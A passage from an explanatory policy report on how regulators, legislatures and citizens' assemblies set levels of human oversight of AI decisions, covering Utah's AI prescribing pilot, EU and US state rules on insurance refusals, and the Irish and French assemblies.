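The EPA can choose a number but has little independence, because the president can dismiss its head. In September 2011, fourteen months before an election, President Obama told the agency to withdraw a tighter ozone limit it had prepared. He cited the burden on a recovering economy, and environmental groups accused him of giving in to industry. He and the groups in effect disagreed about whether g was real. The answer should not have mattered, because the Court had read the Act as excluding both kinds of cost. The agency adopted a tighter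 limit in 2015.

More recent changes have also followed elections. The EPA kept the fine-particle limit at 12 in December 2020, under President Trump, and lowered it to 9 in February 2024, under President Biden. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the whole scientific committee, as the Biden administration had done in 2021. In November 2025 the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own limit of 9, which would restore the limit of 12. It argued that it had skipped parts of the review that the Act requires.

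The arrangement has therefore provided expertise but only some commitment to the target. Still, the procedure slows politicians down, since the agency went to court over the figure of 9 instead of announcing a new one. A legislature that wanted a regulator to hold a human-control target through several elections would also have to protect the regulator's leaders and scientific advisers from dismissal.

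### Utah: how many prescriptions should a doctor check?

A pilot in Utah comes close to setting a target for human control, although the level of control is designed to fall. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system assesses photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams and gels. Utah has relaxed its usual requirement for a licence to practise medicine for the pilot. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physician oversight has three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

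The pilot runs under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract with the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Nolla's parent company. Its oversight methods come from a schedule consisting of the company's own "final proposal and safety protocol". So the company submitted the rules for supervising its product, and the state agreed to them. The company or the Office's director can amend these rules later if all the parties sign.

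In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy denies that companies set their own benchmarks. It says a company may propose them, but the Office and the licensing agency have to approve them. Outside clinicians and a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board comment first, and most applicants go through several rounds of revision. This review is a real check, but the company still makes the first proposal, and reviewers are more likely to argue over the proposed number than to start from a different one.

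The Office also describes the stages for pilots of this type differently from the press:

| Stage | Bruce on Nolla's pilot | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on pilots of this type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review decisions weekly, once they have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and it has missed no mandatory stop |
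| 3 | A physician checks a weekly sample | Auditors check at least 10% of cases each month, plus every reported harm or clinical disagreement |

Even the figure of 500 is uncertain. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th. The larger difference is whether a pilot advances after a set number of patients or only after good results. The Office requires good results, so a pilot that misses a benchmark does not advance.

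The numbers have little published justification. As a general rule, the Office demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, but its answers do not explain why 100 or 500 patients would be enough. Fadul called the first hundred "really critically important" and said that they came after more than 10,000 test cases. Those remarks support having a first stage but do not explain its length.

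Statisticians could estimate the AI's error rate from a sample of 100 patients. If physicians found no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 0.6% if they found none in 500. If physicians agreed with the AI in 95 cases out of 100, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. These estimates don't determine how many errors are acceptable in return for cheaper and quicker treatment. Brian Anderson, who runs an industry group called the Coalition for Health AI, raised the same difficulty about software that detects sepsis. He asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough, and said that "we don't know" (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

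The 95% threshold has a better technical basis than one might infer from the patient counts. In an earlier pilot, a company called Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians in that pilot agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. A threshold far above that rate would require doctors to agree with the software much more often than with one another. But Nolla had reason to expect to pass. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's figure that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

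In all these rules, physician review is a way to keep patients safe. It shrinks as evidence of safety builds up, and a severe adverse event triggers full review again. This approach seems right for acne cream, since most patients probably care more about their skin than about who wrote the prescription. But it would be wrong for any decision that people believe a person ought to make. If software agreed with that person 95% of the time, it would be good at imitating them, but that would not be a reason to remove them.

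The Office does not fit the commitment model well. Its three stated objectives are fostering innovation, learning about AI and protecting the public, so it has its own reasons to consider the short-run drawbacks of control. It can end an agreement at any time or extend one for up to two further years. This flexibility is useful in an experiment, but it means the Office makes no commitment about how much physicians will be checking in 2028. Its powers also cover only state law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

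Outside experts have put pressure on the Office, as Tucker would want. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to object to the Doctronic pilot and to complain that it had heard about the agreement late. The Board wanted the state to suspend the pilot because, in its view, renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. Eleven of its 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which came a day later. The state let the pilot continue, and in early November Tanner reported that a practitioner was still authorising every renewal.

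The Office has since tightened the rules for leaving that phase. Originally the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, so a rarely used drug can no longer advance on the basis of experience with a common one. The regulator made this change without waiting for a new law, which is a fair example of the benefit of delegation. But a larger sample cannot resolve the Board's objection, which was about whether a renewal needs a clinician's judgement at all.

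The Office is now taking part of that question to the legislature. On 24 November 2026 it posted a draft bill, prepared with a state representative, that defines "meaningful review" of medical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed clinician would have to evaluate each output before it reached the patient, with the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. Both later stages of Nolla's pilot would fail this test, and systems that work that way could operate only under a temporary agreement like the one Nolla already has. Legislators would decide what human review means, while the Office and the licensing agency would decide, one company at a time, when patients can go without it.

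## What can a legislature fix in law?

Utah's draft bill would define human review in statute. In 2024, California went further and set a level of human control. Its law SB 1120 lets a health insurer refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary only if a licensed clinician makes the decision, which amounts to a human-control target of 100% for such refusals. Most legislators have chosen looser wording, which leaves others to decide how much a person has to do.

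### From "effectively overseen" to two people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets an open-ended requirement. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The provider has to make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system but, except in remote biometric identification, the article doesn't oblige anyone to check or decide any individual case. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a system that decided well by itself might need very little oversight.

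Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is more definite. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as an automatic refusal of credit does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

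"Solely" is easier to check than "effectively", because an inspector can see whether anybody took part. But a company could satisfy the literal wording by paying a clerk to click "approve", and regulators and courts have spent years closing that loophole. In 2018 Europe's data-protection authorities advised that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. That December, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it.

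US states have written tighter rules for health insurers, which often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before the patient can have it. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, in which 84% used AI or machine learning for some part of their work. California and Illinois passed laws in 2024, and at least four states followed in 2025. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists another seven, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) adds Minnesota and Indiana. The table ranks the main rules on refusals alongside the two EU laws, from the most open-ended wording to the easiest to measure.

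| Requirement | Where it applies | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| People can "effectively" oversee the system | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the controls exist, but not how much people use them |
| No significant decision based "solely" on automated processing | GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person took part |
| AI is not the sole basis of a refusal | Nebraska (2025); Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Minnesota (2026) | Whether a person took part in each refusal |
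| The reviewer uses independent medical judgement | Arizona (2025), Utah (2026) | Who reviewed each refusal, but hardly whether the judgement was independent |
| A qualified clinician makes every refusal on medical grounds | California and Illinois (2024), Washington (2026) | The share of refusals that a clinician decided, which must be 100% |
| Two people separately confirm a match | EU AI Act, Article 14, for remote biometric identification | The number of confirmations |

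States with a "sole basis" rule still let insurers use software for many tasks. Iowa lets an algorithm do the first review of a request, and Georgia's law expressly authorises insurers to automate tasks with AI, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Texas's stricter 2025 law prohibits the use of AI to make adverse determinations, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Illinois and Indiana passed laws in 2026 on "downcoding", in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. In Illinois, software may flag a bill, but a person must make or review every reduction.

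The AI Act's two-person rule looks the most exact, but its effect depends largely on whether the two people check separately. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts a false match one time in ten. If they judge independently, both will accept it one time in a hundred. If the second checker follows the first in half of all cases, both will accept it about 5.5 times in a hundred. An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

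The Commission's 2021 proposal contained this rule without exceptions. The negotiators kept the number but let EU or national law waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Why legislators choose exact or open wording

California's SB 1120 became more specific as legislators amended it seven times. As introduced, it required insurers to have a licensed physician who "supervises" the AI tools that inform their decisions (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The final version, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), provides that AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity.

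Legislators could be this exact partly because they didn't have to invent a unit. Existing law already reserved these refusals for licensed clinicians, and the state already had licences and a regulator to enforce the rule. Legislators started with this historical baseline and decided to keep it now that software could do the work. The bill's sponsor, the California Medical Association, represents about 50,000 physicians and had a clear preference about who should decide. Article 14, by contrast, covers uses ranging from hiring to border checks, and no single profession could take charge of them all.

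Open wording also helps a bill win votes. A legislator who wants a person to decide every case and another who wants only a stop button can both vote for a bill that requires AI to be "effectively overseen". Whoever applies the law then has to settle their disagreement.

The political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan offer a more general explanation in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). They compared US state laws on managed care in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, using a law's length as a rough measure of its detail. Legislators tended to write longer laws when they disagreed with the executive that would carry them out, provided they had the time and staff. On this account, an open phrase can reflect trust in the executive or a lack of time or staff for drafting, as well as a compromise.

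None of the state insurance laws in the table sets an intermediate share such as 20%. A rule that covers every refusal is easier to defend in public. Julie Willoughby, the Republican who wrote Arizona's law, said it ensures that "a doctor, not a computer, is making medical decisions", according to Becker's *How states are regulating AI in health insurance coverage*. Supporters of a 20% target could not make that argument, because they would have to explain why four patients in five don't need a doctor's decision.

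### Who fills the gaps

Standards bodies are writing one interpretation of Article 14, and national regulators are writing others. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a paragraph-by-paragraph guideline to the article. Inspectors will then need a way to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works in practice. A checklist could confirm that the benefits agency's software has an override button, but only a study could show whether officials notice when they should press it.

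At least 25 US states have issued insurance guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' organisation. The bulletin covers all kinds of insurance and tells insurers to document how they use AI and to control the risks. It came out before California passed its law.

Even SB 1120 leaves gaps. One sentence bans AI from denying, delaying or modifying care, which suggests that software may approve a treatment by itself. The next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. That could include approvals, although the sentence refers back to a passage that covers only denials and modifications. An insurer normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health, but the law sets no minimum time that a clinician must spend on the file.

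### Do people now do more of the deciding?

Requiring a doctor to make a decision doesn't guarantee that the doctor will give it much attention. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 30 minutes each, as in the invented benefits agency, they would have taken 150,000 hours. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. Patients in California, where the rule reserving refusals for clinicians was already in force, sued the company.

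This case is indirect evidence because it predates the new AI laws. KFF's review of those laws describes what the states require but gives no figures on whether clinicians now decide more cases or spend longer on them. It would be early for such figures, since Arizona's law took effect in July 2026, those of Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois downcoding law follows in 2028. Researchers would also have to separate the laws' effect from that of a voluntary pledge many insurers made in 2025 to have medical professionals review refusals that involve clinical issues.

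States could make this easier by collecting data on how often clinicians overrule AI, which would indicate human influence better than data on how widely insurers use it. Maryland's 2025 law requires quarterly reports on whether insurers used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association, but those reports would not show how often clinicians overruled it. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reports that a Rhode Island bill to make regulators collect data on insurers' use of technology failed in 2025.

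### The case for legislators and its limits

The case for letting legislators choose the level is that they have powers and face checks that expert bodies mostly lack. They vote in public, so people can find out who supported a target. An opposing party has a reason to look for faults in the bill. Legislators can pay for the staff a target requires, such as the six full-time officials who would review 20% of refusals at the benefits agency, and they can back the target with penalties. Under SB 1120, for example, a health plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime. Voters can also remove legislators who choose badly, though hardly anyone votes on this issue alone.

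These advantages don't always appear in practice. SB 1120 had no opposition when it left the Senate, according to the bill's page on the California State Senate website. Congress has struggled to use its power over spending. Since January 2026, Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, has used AI vendors to review some treatment requests in six states. In May, Congress's auditors concluded that the government should have submitted the scheme to Congress first. A House committee then voted to cut off the scheme's funding for 2027, but by the summer neither chamber had passed the spending bill that contained the ban. In July, a Senate attempt to repeal the scheme failed in a party-line vote.

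Limited technical expertise is a more serious weakness. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and many state legislators work part-time with few staff. This shows in some of the drafting, such as SB 1120's requirement that an insurer's software "does not directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee", which no tool that affects medical care could guarantee. But legislators who lack expertise in AI may know the work that AI is taking over. Willoughby is an emergency-room trauma nurse, according to Digital Health Insights, and she didn't need to understand machine learning to have a well-informed view on who should refuse a treatment.

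Colorado shows what can happen when legislators pass a broad law before settling the details. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked for changes. Legislators tried several times in 2025 to amend it, but only delayed it. In May 2026 they replaced it with a much narrower law, which drops the duty of reasonable care and no longer requires companies that use high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact.

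### Washington against the states

By then Colorado was also under pressure from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and Colorado's was the only law it named. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. A court suspended enforcement, and Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the rewrite, since the governor had wanted changes from the start.

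The federal government has had less success in Minnesota, where it supported xAI's challenge to a ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company has appealed.

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts of the past year as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. In that statement, the Federal Trade Commission argues that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replies that the agency has no such power.

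The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. But it would preserve state rules on how organisations use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The insurance laws would probably survive, because they regulate insurers that use the software.

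Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress in June 2026 to remove the override from an earlier draft of the plan. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Trahan now wants a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. A minimum would suit a rule like California's, but somebody would still have to decide which of two laws protects people more. That could be difficult if, for example, one state required a clinician for every refusal and another required two people for the riskiest ones.

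For now, the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 limits the state insurance rules much more than anything in the current dispute. Under the act, most state insurance law does not apply to plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and most workers with insurance through an employer are in such plans. KFF expects the act to override state rules on AI in claims review too. Federal rules still entitle workers in these plans to a "full and fair" review of their claims, but the Labor Department has not yet explained what that means when software does the reviewing.

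## How does a citizens' assembly decide, and can it settle on a number?

Legislators have mostly avoided intermediate levels of human control, such as 20% of refusals. Members of a citizens' assembly may find it easier to choose such a level, because they don't stand for re-election and have several weekends to study the trade-off. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from an Irish assembly that voted on time limits for abortion and a French one that looked for ways to meet a climate target the government already had.

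### From mandate to response

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted 733 assemblies and similar exercises between 1986 and October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes assemblies. Most follow roughly the same steps.

The public body that commissions an assembly first writes its mandate. In *Before the Assembly*, DemocracyNext recommends a neutral question in plain language and a public promise to respond to the recommendations or act on them. A separate organisation should run the assembly, so that the commissioner doesn't control the agenda. In Ireland, parliament's resolution also set the number of members at 99 and required the assembly to decide by a majority of those present and voting.

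Organisers then invite people at random, often 10,000 to 30,000 of them. They draw the members from those who volunteer, using a second lottery with demographic quotas. Local assemblies usually have 25 to 40 members and national ones 100 or more.

Members first study evidence prepared by experts chosen to represent different views, and they question speakers, including some they requested. They then discuss the evidence in small groups, where a trained facilitator tries to make sure everyone speaks. DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days in total, and many national assemblies have taken 15 to 25.

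In most assemblies, members draft recommendations in groups and then vote on them together. Some organisers forward only proposals with over 75% support, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which argues that assemblies should decide how companies may use personal data. The body that commissioned the assembly then replies, ideally with reasons for anything it rejects.

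### How well can 100 people stand in for a country?

If half of a population holds some view, the share holding it in a random group of n people will fall within 1.96 × √(0.25/n) of one half about 95% of the time. That margin is about 10 percentage points for 100 members and about 15 for 40. A 55 to 45 split in an assembly of 100 is therefore weak evidence of which side has a majority in the population, but a 70 to 30 split is good evidence.

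Random selection can also leave out small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the population, the chance that a random 40 people include none of its members is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, and the chance that they include at most one is about 8%. Quotas prevent this for any trait the organisers think to include, but organisers seldom include the experiences that would matter most for a human-control target. If 2% of adults had been refused a benefit, for example, a random 100 would include none of them about 13% of the time.

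All these figures are calculated as if everyone invited accepts, but very few do. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent letters to 30,000 households and got about 1,750 volunteers for 110 places, a response of just under 6%. FIDE's *Organising a Democratic Lottery*, a European guide to the method, points out that some groups also respond less often than others.

Self-selection can skew an assembly as much as chance can. Suppose the public is evenly split on whether people should review AI decisions, but 6% of supporters accept the invitation and only 4% of opponents do. Supporters would then make up 60% of the volunteers. Quotas for age and region would correct little of this unless opinion varied with age or region, and a larger assembly would reduce chance error but not this bias. Organisers can add a quota for opinion itself, as Climate Assembly UK did for level of concern about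 climate change, using a poll to set the proportions. This works only if organisers know beforehand which opinion matters and can measure it in the wider public.

The Irish assembly's recruiters went door to door and filled quotas based on the census. Its chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, told parliament that the sample was representative "within the confines of what is possible" with 99 people (Oireachtas, 2017). The assembly's first vote provides a rough check. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reported that 13% of members wanted to keep Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion as it stood, compared with 16% of the public in a poll the month before. With 91 members voting, the closeness of these figures would partly be luck.

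### Ireland: how 12 weeks became the limit

The ban dated from 1983, when the Eighth Amendment to the constitution gave "the unborn" and the mother an equal right to life. The assembly spent five weekends on the ban between November 2016 and April 2017. Members heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy groups and six women affected by it, and the public sent in over 13,000 submissions.

On the last weekend, members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the amendment in full. They then voted 51 to 38 to replace it with a clause leaving the law on abortion to the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament. The next day they voted on what that law should contain. For each possible reason for an abortion, they could choose "never", a limit of 12 weeks, a limit of 22 weeks or no time limit, or decline to give an opinion. The transcript published by the Citizens' Assembly (2017) gives every count. These are four of the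 thirteen:

| Reason for the abortion | Never | Up to 12 weeks | Up to 22 weeks | No time limit | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life | 1 | 8 | 12 | 62 | 4 |
| Rape | 9 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 4 |
| Socio-economic reasons | 23 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| No reason required | 29 | 25 | 23 | 4 | 6 |

The last row led to the 12-week limit, but it doesn't look much like a decision for 12 weeks. More members chose "never" than any single limit. The organisers had announced in advance that they would add the three permissive columns together to see whether a majority wanted abortion to be legal, and then report how that majority divided. The total was 52 votes out of 81, the 64% reported in headlines. The sociologist Evelyn Mahon included the six members without an opinion in the total and arrived at just under 60%, in an article that newDemocracy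 republished as *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017). Within the 52, the 12-week limit beat 22 weeks by two votes, an order that a different random sample could easily have reversed. In the case of rape, 22 weeks and no limit tied at 25 votes each, and Laffoy used a casting vote for 22 weeks.

A better argument for 12 weeks, which the assembly didn't use, is that it was the median choice. When the options are ordered from strictest to most permissive, fewer than half of the members fall on either side of it. If each member preferred limits closer to the one they chose, 12 weeks would have beaten 22 weeks by 54 to 27 in a straight contest, because everyone who voted "never" would have preferred the earlier limit. It would also have beaten a complete ban by 52 to 29. Both margins are too large to be a likely accident of sampling.

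This only shows that 12 weeks was the median of the options on the ballot, which the clinical advisers had picked. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the advisers, explained that by 12 weeks most women know they are pregnant and can usually end the pregnancy with medication, while after 22 weeks the foetus might be born alive. One member had asked why there was no option of 18 weeks. Adding an option of 15 or 18 weeks might have moved the median.

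Campaigners on both sides attacked the limits. A spokeswoman for the Pro Life Campaign said that 12 weeks was "plucked from thin air", according to The Irish Post's *Ireland's Eighth Amendment Committee votes in favour of legalising unrestricted terminations*. The Abortion Rights Campaign, which wanted much wider access, called such limits "arbitrary". The doctors' reasons answer the first charge fairly well. But the members disagreed about how much weight a woman's choice should have against the life of a foetus, and medical facts about pills and survival could not settle that.

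The government sent the report to a special parliamentary committee, which had three months from its first public meeting to reach conclusions (MerrionStreet, the government's news service). In December 2017 the committee voted 14 to 6 to repeal the amendment. It rejected a 22-week limit by 17 votes to 4 (Oireachtas, *Completion of the Examination of the Report and Recommendations*, 2017) and backed 12 weeks by 12 to 5, with four abstentions. It also rejected the assembly's proposals on socio-economic reasons and non-fatal foetal abnormalities (The Irish Times, *Eighth Amendment committee agrees to recommend abortion law changes*).

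The committee justified 12 weeks by arguing, in a motion printed by Her.ie (2017), that a law allowing abortion only after rape or incest would be too complex, so it would be more appropriate to require no reason in early pregnancy. The politicians therefore reached the assembly's number through a practical argument that had little to do with how the assembly's members had split.

In May 2018, voters approved the change by 1,429,981 to 723,632, or 66.4%, on a turnout of 64%. The new clause reads "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy" (referendum.ie, *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*). It contains no time limit, so voters did not decide directly on the number, although the government had published its plan for a 12-week law two months before the vote. That December the lower house, the Dáil, passed the law by 90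 votes to 15, with 12 abstentions, and the upper house passed it by 27 to 5.

The law also requires a three-day wait that was never on the assembly's ballot. The wait falls between a doctor's certification and the abortion, and both have to take place within the 12 weeks (Irish Statute Book, *Health (Regulation of Termination of Pregnancy) Act 2018*), so in effect it shortens the limit without changing the number. Ministers added it late on to win the support of the deputy prime minister, Simon Coveney, according to The Irish Times' *Bill to remove three-day abortion wait likely to pass* (2026). In June 2026 the Dáil voted 86 to 70 to remove the wait, as the Offaly Independent's *Dáil votes to remove mandatory three-day wait for abortion* (2026) reported.

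### France: 149 proposals for a target already set

President Emmanuel Macron promised the Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a rise in fuel tax. Its 150 members, selected from random telephone numbers, subject to quotas, met from October 2019. Their mandate was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The 40% target was already in French law, so in the terms used for central banks, the convention had instrument independence but not goal independence.

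In June 2020 the members adopted 149 proposals, most of them almost unanimously. They rejected a 28-hour working week, and only about 60% of them voted to lower the speed limit on motorways to 110 km/h. So they did choose some numbers, but as ways to meet a 40% target that others had set. Nobody had asked them whether 40% was enough, and six months later EU leaders raised the EU's target from 40% to 55%.

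Macron had promised to send the proposals "without a filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. How far the government kept this promise depends on who is counting:

- Macron accepted 146 of the 149, or 98%, and refused three, including the new speed limit and a 4% levy on large dividends.
- By the government's count, its main climate bill of February 2021 took up 46 of them, or 31%.
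- The environmental news site Reporterre estimated that spring that the government had adopted about 10% without weakening them.

The three counts measure agreement in principle, inclusion in one bill and adoption unchanged. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their proposals, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring the 40% cut closer.

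### What happens when members have to choose a level

A level is easier to track through parliament than a long list of measures. Anyone can see that the Irish law sets a limit of 12 weeks, though the three-day wait is easier to miss. In France, a proposal to require home insulation could become a subsidy for it, and people could argue for years about whether that counts as adopting the proposal.

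The French government arguably also gave its citizens the harder half of the work by asking them how to reach the target instead of what it should be. Whether 149 measures add up to a 40% cut is a question for engineers and economists, while the size of the cut depends a good deal on what people are willing to give up for future generations. The best defence of the mandate is that its reference to social justice gave members a value judgement to make about whether drivers, homeowners or shareholders would pay.

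But members disagree more about a level than about a list. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of the policies that assemblies proposed had the support of over 90% of members. Members who draft a proposal together can soften it until nearly everyone accepts it, but with a number they can only split the difference. In Ireland, none of the gestational limits for abortion without a stated reason won even 50% support. An organiser who forwards only proposals with at least 75% support would probably never forward a contested level.

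The rule for counting the votes therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an assembly of 100 had to choose the share of refusals that officials at the invented benefits agency must re-decide, and voted like this:

| Share to re-decide | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 15 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 25 |

The most popular option is 5%. The median is 20%, because 45 members want less and 35 want more. The average is 35.5%. Three reasonable rules give three different targets from the same votes, so whoever writes the mandate should choose the rule before anyone sees the result.

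The median is probably the best of the three. If members prefer levels closer to their own, it beats every other option in a head-to-head vote, and it gives them little reason to exaggerate. A member who wants 50% could raise the average by voting for 100%, but this wouldn't move the median. However, members may not always prefer closer levels when the question is human control. Some may want a person to decide every case but, if that is impossible, prefer 0% to 20% because they see a partial check as an expensive pretence. If many members felt this way, there might be no level that beat all the others.

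### Do members learn, and who influences them?

Much of the best evidence comes from deliberative polls, which are similar to citizens' assemblies and were invented by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of people hear experts and talk in small groups for a weekend, then answer a questionnaire in private instead of drafting recommendations. In *Considered Opinions* (2002), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell studied about 300 people who met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. Afterwards, the participants answered more factual questions correctly, and the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%.

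A later poll, *America in One Room*, had a proper control group. In 2019 about 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing subjects such as immigration and health care, while over 800 others only answered the questions. Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart, and the control group did not show the same shift. This is good evidence that deliberation changes minds. It is harder to test whether it changes them for the better, because there is no correct answer to how many immigrants a country should admit or how many refusals a person should re-decide.

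Confident or educated members might sway the rest. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no regular tendency for groups to move to extremes or towards the views of men, the rich or the better educated. Fishkin has an obvious interest in the method, but the data set is large and covers many subjects. The polls had trained moderators and balanced briefing papers, so the findings apply to well-run deliberation. In an experiment for *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Paolo Spada and James Vreeland (2013) had some moderators take sides and found that this could influence participants.

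Experts may influence an assembly's members more than the members influence each other. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer's *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) studied a citizens' jury of 12 people on the future of a road through an Australian rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they were taking in information than during the discussions that followed. A single jury is weak evidence, but if the pattern is common, the choice of speakers matters at least as much as the quality of the debate. In France, Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues (2022) observed the climate convention and described its proposals as a joint product of the members and the experts who supported them.

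Kyi and colleagues summarise the research as showing that elites can't easily manipulate assemblies through framing. That seems fair for what speakers say in the room, but less certain for the options on the ballot paper. In the Irish transcript, Laffoy refused to put one table's rewording of the constitutional question to a vote. But members got the list of reasons for an abortion extended from eight to thirteen, including the socio-economic reasons that the committee later rejected. The time limits of 12 and 22 weeks stayed as the doctors had drafted them.

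## What have citizens said about human control when they deliberated on AI?

Members of citizens' assemblies on AI have mostly written their own proposals, which tend to ask for people to stay in charge without specifying how much people should do. No organiser is known to have given them a list of levels of human control, similar to the time limits on the ballot paper of the Irish assembly on abortion. Their proposals are direct evidence of what residents want from AI after some study, but only indirect evidence of how residents would set a target, because nobody asked them to set one.

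### Snohomish County: a person checks every harmful result

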